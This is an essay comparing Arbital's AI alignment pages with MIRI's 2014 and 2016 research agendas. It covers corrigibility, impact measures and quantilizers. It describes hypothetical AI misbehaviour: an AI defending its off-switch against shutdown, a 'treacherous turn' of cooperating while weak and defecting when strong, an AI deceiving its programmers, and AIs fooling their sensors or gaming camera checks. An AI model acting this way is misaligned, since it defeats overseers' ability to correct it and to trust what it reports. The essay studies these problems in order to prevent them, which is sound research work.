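Another framework makes the AI uncertain about which utility function is right and lets it learn from evidence. Arbital's page "Problem of fully updated deference" explains why this approach to the shutdown problem "doesn't stop an AI from defending its off-switch". An AI that thinks it may be wrong about what is good should listen when people try to stop it, but their objections matter to it only as evidence. Once it has learned all it expects to learn from them, it has no further reason to give way, and if its framework was faulty to begin with, it may be confidently wrong.

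### Finding problems in advance

Yudkowsky wrote on Arbital that people may need to have solved a problem by the time an AI first crosses the relevant threshold for advanced agents. He did not intend the thresholds as a signal to start work. "Methodology of foreseeable difficulties", under "Advanced safety" in the tree, gives the argument for this.

The argument depends on what Arbital calls context change problems, in which an AI behaves well up to some level of ability and worse beyond it. Reading the AI's thoughts while it is still weak would not always reveal these problems, even with complete transparency, because the weaker AI may not yet have formed any bad intention. For example, an AI that doesn't know it has an off-switch can't be planning to stop people from pressing it. Watching the AI closely will therefore miss some important problems, which people have to work out by theory.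 Yudkowsky, presumably the page's author, accepted that theory might miss some too, but did not think this was an excuse for not trying.

The author was especially concerned about a "treacherous turn", in which an AI cooperates while it is weak and stops once it is strong enough to get away with it. The author argued that if even one of the many proposed cases is real, people will at some stage have to recognise the danger before they have experienced it. This is a good reason to do some theory, but it gives little help in deciding which of the proposed cases are real, and a small field could easily spend years on the wrong ones. The author found no real arguments against the method in the literature, but expected critics to call it too pessimistic or out of touch with reality. The author replied that people were far too optimistic, but never added the examples to back this up. The author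 hoped that a respected academic consensus on the most obvious difficulties would force optimists to explain why they disagreed.

The "methodology of unbounded analysis", also under "Advanced safety", is one way to do theory, in which researchers ask what they would know how to build if computing power were unlimited. Arbital's main example is AIXI, a theoretical agent that would fit in a page of Python and be superintelligent on an infinitely powerful computer. By contrast, another page is about the problem of building an agent that makes as much diamond as possible, given vast computing power. If nobody can solve that problem, faster computers won't be enough, because our understanding of how to point an AI at things in the world is incomplete.

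Unbounded analysis has limits. For example, Christiano thought the only robust argument for the orthogonality thesis was about unbounded agents, and that it left open how efficient a real AI with the same goals could be.

Arbital's page on the AI safety mindset, again under "Advanced safety", recommends asking how a design could go wrong instead of imagining it going right. Its child pages say that researchers should show their competence by breaking proposals, as in computer security. If researchers answer an objection to a plan by citing a fact that makes it safe, they should note that the plan depends on that fact. The child pages also warn about an AI that works often enough for its users to relax, like a robotic car that steers almost perfectly but sometimes drives off a cliff.

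The page "Executable philosophy" is directly under the top page. It defines the term as philosophy that aims for a trustworthy answer, or a "meta-answer", in limited time and in a form that people can use to build an AI. The pages on value show why Yudkowsky wanted this, since an AI project can't wait for philosophers to agree about what is good. One of his proposals, coherent extrapolated volition, is to have a superintelligence do what people would want if they knew what it knew, thought as fast as it did and understood themselves. This would give the AI a procedure for finding out what is good without settling the question in advance, which is presumably the sort of thing he meant by a meta-answer.

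### How capable an AI?

A commenter under "Methodology of foreseeable difficulties" wrote that people often object to particular problems rather than to foresight in general. The example was self-referential reasoning, or how an AI should reason about itself. The commenter said that no one had clearly described a possible "capability state", a set of things an AI can and cannot do, in which our poor understanding of self-referential reasoning leads to catastrophe. Such a description would help show that the problem might be critical, and would also be a way to find out exactly what the problem is.

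This is a fair test, and the off-switch example passes it because Yudkowsky named the two abilities that would cause the trouble and explained how. The page shows no reply to the comment, but Yudkowsky (2016) adopted much the same standard in *Distinguish which advanced-agent properties lead to the foreseeable difficulty*. He wrote that anyone who predicts difficult or dangerous behaviour should specify which kinds of advancement would produce it. He didn't present this as an answer to the commenter or apply it to self-referential reasoning, so the specific complaint stands.

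The other objection, under "Advanced agent properties", concerns epistemic efficiency. An AI is epistemically efficient, relative to you, if you can't predict which way its estimates will be wrong. It might not know exactly how many hydrogen atoms are in the Sun, but you couldn't predict that its figure would be 10% too high. Yudkowsky had written that safety methods could matter even for an AI without this property, such as one that could invent nanotechnology but was instructed not to model human minds in detail.

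The commenter found this misleading, because in their discussions Yudkowsky often described the problems as hard specifically for AIs that were not yet efficient, especially at predicting people. On Arbital, the commenter accused him of seeming to "equivocate" between the view that researchers should concentrate on extremely powerful agents and the view that most of the key difficulties come at intermediate levels, where an AI is better than people at some tasks and worse at others. The commenter also doubted many of his specific views about which tasks would be easy, and preferred to design control systems that work across a wide range of capability states.

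The surviving copies don't show who wrote either objection. Both use the unusual phrase "capability state", so the same person may well have written both. Christiano is the most likely candidate, since he was debating these subjects with Yudkowsky on the site and had similar doubts about how confidently Yudkowsky made his claims.

No reply from Yudkowsky appears under this comment either. The sentence about nanotechnology is missing from the final text, although the page still describes efficiency as sufficient but not necessary for various dangerous abilities. The domain covers both levels of power. Arbital's "omnipotence test" checks whether an AI would produce disastrous outcomes if it suddenly became all-powerful and all-knowing, while the pages on task-directed AGI are about machines with deliberate limits. Yudkowsky could have said that the omnipotence test is a stress test for these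 limited machines, because a design that is safe only while it is weak might not stay safe for long. But anyone building an AI of intermediate ability would also need to know what it does badly, which the omnipotence test can't show.

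## How did the domain compare with MIRI's agenda papers?

MIRI produced two technical research agendas, one shortly before Yudkowsky started the alignment domain and one while he was writing it. *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) is about the theory people would need before they could justifiably trust a machine smarter than themselves. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) covers how to keep learning systems doing what their operators want as the systems become more capable. Arbital's page tree matches the second agenda much better. All eight of the second agenda's problems have a close counterpart in the tree, compared with nine of the first agenda's fifteen.

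### What the papers set out to do

The 2014 agenda starts from three challenges: building an agent that reliably pursues whatever goals people give it, specifying good goals formally, and making the agent cooperate while its programmers correct their mistakes. The first challenge takes up four of the paper's six topics. Soares and Fallenstein wanted a formal account of the problem before anyone had a working system, and used chess to explain why. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that the Mechanical Turk, a supposed chess-playing machine, couldn't be a mere mechanism, because no move in chess follows by necessity from the position. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an ideal program that searches a tree of possible moves. No computer could search the whole tree, but a practical shortcut is hard to justify without the idea of the tree. Arbital has a page on the Mechanical Turk under its methodology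 of unbounded analysis, presumably to make the same point.

Soares and Fallenstein chose problems that were tractable, uncrowded, focused on alignment, and unsafe to leave to later AI systems. They thought program verification was crucial but left it out because many people already worked on it. They also left out computer vision, since an AI that sees badly could still safely help with it. By contrast, an AI with a motive to deceive its programmers shouldn't be trusted to solve the problem of deceptive AIs. They admitted that some of their topics sounded like general AI research and might help people build more capable systems. But they expected that such systems could arrive without this theory, and that people would then probably be unable to align them. This is a good reason to start on the theory early, though it doesn't show that anyone could finish it in time.

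The 2016 agenda concerns two obstacles. It is hard to give an AI the right objective, and an AI with a slightly wrong one may do great harm. For example, an AI looking for a cure for Parkinson's disease might harmlessly rent some computers, or it might fill the world with robotic laboratories that damage the biosphere. These obstacles correspond to the last two topics of the 2014 agenda, and Taylor and colleagues left the other four to the earlier paper. They looked for problems that seemed tractable in machine learning at the time, but rejected any solution that would predictably fail for a more capable system, such as one that depends on the AI never discovering some fact.

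### Matching problems

The 2014 agenda lists fourteen technical problems and one philosophical problem, normative uncertainty. Two of the fifteen reappear in the 2016 agenda, one under a new name.

| Problem | Agenda | What it asks | Nearest page in Arbital's alignment tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naturalized induction | 2014 | How can an agent learn about a world that contains it? | None, though "Cartesian agent" covers agents separate from their world |
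| Ontology identification | 2014 | How can an AI find the things its goals refer to in its model of the world? | "Ontology identification problem" |
| Theory of counterfactuals | 2014 | What would happen if an agent did something else? | None |
| Logical counterfactuals | 2014 | What would that imply about other programs, such as copies of the agent? | None |
| Impossible possibilities | 2014 | How can a limited reasoner consider worlds that may turn out to be contradictory? | None |
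| Logical priors | 2014 | How probable should it think a logical statement is to begin with? | None |
| Vingean reflection | 2014 | How can an agent reason about a smarter one? | "Vingean reflection" |
| Löbian obstacle | 2014 | How can an agent trust another that reasons the same way, without paradox? | "Tiling agents theory" |
| Corrigibility | 2014 | How can an AI reason as though it may be dangerously flawed? | "Hard problem of corrigibility" |
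| Utility indifference | 2014 | How can people switch an AI's goals without giving it a reason to cause or prevent the switch? | "Utility indifference" |
| Domesticity, or impact measures | Both | How can an AI avoid large side effects? | "Low impact" |
| Multi-level world-models | 2014 | How can an AI build a model with several levels of description from its senses? | None |
| Ambiguity identification | Both | How can an AI notice what its training data leaves open? | "Identifying ambiguous inductions" |
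| Operator modeling | 2014 | How can an AI extract people's preferences from a model of them? | "Meta-rules for (narrow) value learning are still unsolved" |
| Normative uncertainty | 2014 | What should one do when unsure what is right? | "Moral uncertainty" |
| Robust human imitation | 2016 | How can an AI imitate people doing difficult work? | "Safe training procedures for human-imitators" |
| Informed oversight | 2016 | How can an AI help a person judge its actions? | "Informed oversight" |
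| Generalizable environmental goals | 2016 | How can an AI pursue something in the world and not just in its sensors? | "Environmental goals" |
| Conservative concepts | 2016 | How can an AI learn a concept that excludes odd cases? | "Conservative concept boundary" |
| Mild optimization | 2016 | How can an AI pursue a goal without trying too hard? | "Mild optimization" |
| Averting instrumental incentives | 2016 | How can an AI lack the usual motives to deceive people and compete for resources? | "Averting instrumental pressures" |

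The domain has no page on multi-level world-models, but they probably explain why its subject list includes a note to "Benja" about multi-level representation. The 2014 agenda's references give Fallenstein's first name as "Benja."

The pages are not simply popular versions of the papers, because Arbital covered some topics before the second agenda did. Yudkowsky (2016) had described conservative concepts, impact measures, ambiguous inductions and mild optimization in *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI* by 14 April 2016. The second agenda must be later, since it cites *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a paper by Dario Amodei and colleagues from that June. Still, in the second agenda, Taylor and colleagues took the name "inductive ambiguity identification" from the 2014 agenda. They also thanked Christiano for seeding many of their initial ideas and acknowledged his strong influence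 on informed oversight and human imitation.

It is harder to establish who wrote each page. Arbital's index by editor lists "Corrigibility" under Soares, and "Ontology identification problem" and "Identifying ambiguous inductions" under Yudkowsky. But the index lists each page under only one person, and it lists "Eliezer's vision for Arbital" under Eric Bruylant, so it isn't a reliable guide to authorship.

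In the comments under *Open subproblems*, Christiano disagreed with the approach. He thought almost all of these problems could become ordinary learning problems. For instance, a person would reject plans with huge side effects, and the AI would learn to avoid such plans. He also pointed out that hand-coding had a poor record compared with learning. Yudkowsky, who evidently wrote the reply, worried that nobody could test this disagreement before it mattered. A simple system might seem to learn a concept perfectly only because the test was similar to the training. He was happy for people to try both approaches. The 2016 agenda is something of a compromise, since it keeps Yudkowsky's separate problems but often treats them as questions of how to train a system to solve them.

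### Logical uncertainty and decision theory

Four of the six problems without a page are about logical uncertainty or decision theory. To explain logical uncertainty, Soares and Fallenstein imagined a box containing a complicated machine that drops a ball into one of two chutes. Ordinary probability theory allows you to be unsure which machine is in the box, but it assumes that if you knew, you would also know which chute the ball would fall into. A real reasoner might know every part of the machine and still be unable to work this out.

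The problem in decision theory is to say what would happen if an agent did something that it won't do. Suppose a program plays the prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself. In this game each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. If the program treats the copy's move as fixed, it will defect. But the copy will make the same choice, and a good theory should account for that. It should also cover a copy written in another programming language, or an opponent that makes the same choice only 98% of the time.

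Yudkowsky did cover decision theory on Arbital. The subject list includes logical decision theory and naturalized induction under "Reflectivity problems", and the index by editor credits him with pages on Newcomb's problem, a puzzle about choosing between boxes when someone has predicted your choice. It credits Jaime Sevilla Molina with pages on Löb's theorem and "modal combat", in which programs play the prisoner's dilemma by proving facts about each other. The 2014 agenda reports a promising result of this kind, that some programs can cooperate in a single round without letting others exploit them. But none of these pages is in the alignment tree. Logical uncertainty has no page there either, and the subject list mentions it only in a note about how to view optimization.

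Readers who kept to the tree therefore missed an area in which researchers soon made progress. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) describes the "logical inductor", a 2016 model of a reasoner with limited computing power. Its beliefs come closer to the laws of probability over time, and it can make well-calibrated predictions about other programs and trust its own reasoning. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) adds that the theory avoids the Gödelian obstacles agents face in reasoning about improved versions of themselves. But according to *ARCHES*, the theory doesn't give useful estimates of how much computation a reasoner would need. Progress on Vingean reflection, which the tree does cover, was narrower. *Embedded Agency* (2019) reports results only for limited kinds of agent, such as those that accept any option above a threshold.

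*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) argues that people would have to trust an AI before leaving it to work out which decision theory they would choose if they had longer to think, and that existing theory might not be enough even to justify that trust.

### What the papers left out

The agendas say much less than Arbital about the people who might build advanced AI. Arbital has pages on arms races, the extra time that alignment takes, and the "moral hazards" facing an AI's owners. The 2014 agenda has one paragraph on the danger of giving a few operators total control, and largely sets the ethical questions aside. The 2016 agenda doesn't discuss that danger. Neither paper covers mindcrime. The nearest thing is a footnote in the 2014 agenda saying that alignment should take account of the interests of animals and of any sentient machines we build. The papers have no glossary like Arbital's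 because they define terms as they need them.

The most important omission is probably the pivotal act, Arbital's term for something an AI could do that would drastically change the situation for everyone afterwards. Arbital's *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI* gives pivotal acts as one reason to build an AI for limited tasks. If the AI's users can choose a pivotal task, finding a safe way to do it may be easier than specifying everything people value. The 2016 agenda says a lot about how to limit an AI, but doesn't explain how a limited AI would help if somebody else built an unlimited one.

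### Mild optimization

Yudkowsky, like Taylor and colleagues, wanted an AI that does a job well enough and then stops. Arbital's *Mild optimization* uses the example of painting one car pink. It distinguishes mild optimization from low impact because an AI might try as hard as it could to reduce its impact, and so find any flaw in how people had measured impact. Limiting the goal isn't enough either, because an AI that scores 1 for painting at least one car pink and 0 otherwise will still prefer a 99.99% chance of success to 99.9%, and could use vast resources to improve its odds.

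A "satisficer" would accept any plan with, say, a 95% chance of success, but extreme plans also meet that threshold. The 2016 agenda gives the example of an AI ordered to make at least 1,234,567 paperclips with 99.9% confidence. The first plan it finds might be to make as many as physically possible. Arbital adds that a satisficer might turn itself into a maximizer, since this would probably meet the threshold too.

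Both then turn to Taylor's "quantilizer", which she had proposed in 2015. Suppose an AI could choose among 10,000 plans, all equally likely under some starting measure. A quantilizer set to 1% ranks them by their chance of success and picks one of the best 100 at random. If the top plan is secretly catastrophic, a maximizer will certainly choose it, but the quantilizer has only a 1% chance of doing so. More generally, no plan becomes more than 100 times as likely as it was under the starting measure, so the expected harm is at most 100 times that of a plan picked at random from that measure. This is reassuring only if random plans are very safe. Taylor and colleagues thought the main difficulty was finding a measure that makes random plans safe while still making the top 1% likely to work.

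Arbital describes quantilizers more loosely, in terms of outcomes compared with doing nothing, and raises a different concern: if good long-run outcomes are very unlikely without the AI's help, a quantilizer might deliberately fall short of them. The main advantage Arbital sees in quantilizers is that, unlike satisficers, they are not indifferent between staying as they are and becoming maximizers or building more powerful optimizers. It describes this kind of stability as the key to the whole problem, and predicts that progress will come mainly from theory because failures of stability are hard to reproduce in the machine learning systems of the time.

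Taylor and colleagues were more interested in experiments. They suggested building video games with exploitable glitches and looking for AIs that score well without using them. This would test in practice whether an AI tries too hard, but an AI that plays mildly might still build a ruthless optimizer if it had the chance. They discussed that danger mostly in their section on instrumental incentives, whereas Arbital treats it as central. Arbital better explains why the problem is hard, but the paper is more useful to someone looking for an experiment to run.

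### Differences in form

The papers connect their problems to other people's research far more thoroughly than the domain does. Both *Open subproblems* and the 2016 agenda illustrate ambiguous inductions with an old story about a program that seemed to recognise tanks but had learned to tell sunny days from cloudy ones. Yudkowsky said that an AI should notice both possibilities and ask which one its user meant. Taylor and colleagues also discussed several existing methods, including "Knows What It Knows" learning, in which a system keeps a set of plausible rules, answers only when they all agree, and otherwise asks a person. They noted that efficient versions existed only for simple sets of rules, and that the guarantees failed if none of the rules was right.

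They also gave more technical detail on environmental goals. In their example, an AI is supposed to put a sandwich in a room but fools its sensors with a photograph and a rock of the right weight. They suggested describing each state of the world by a few features that predict what the AI would see next, and scoring the state by how close its features are to those of a state with a real sandwich. The photograph would then fail, because moving the camera would expose it. The AI could still feed itself a complete virtual world, so they proposed also limiting how quickly the features may change. They said this sketch needed more work. In a comment on Arbital, Christiano gave a real case that the agenda lacks, in which a robot had learned to hold a block where its cameras saw it as being in a slot, although it was far away.

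Neither agenda claims to have solved its main problems, but both are complete papers with named authors and references. Arbital's *Open subproblems* ends with a note that it is a work in progress, and the opening of *Mild optimization* lists thirteen alternative names, including "optimehzation". Other people could edit the Arbital pages, and readers could argue below them. LessWrong's copies are still accumulating related work. GreaterWrong's mirror of the *Mild optimization* copy lists posts from 2011 to 2026. The oldest include Stuart Armstrong's "Satisficers want to become maximisers", whose point the page makes without mentioning him.

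### MIRI since 2024

MIRI no longer prioritizes this research. In its January 2024 strategy update, it put policy and public communication ahead of technical research because it thought alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time without government action to slow AI development. It parted ways with its agent foundations team later that year. In 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares, who had each co-written one of the agendas, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which calls for an international halt to the development of superintelligence.
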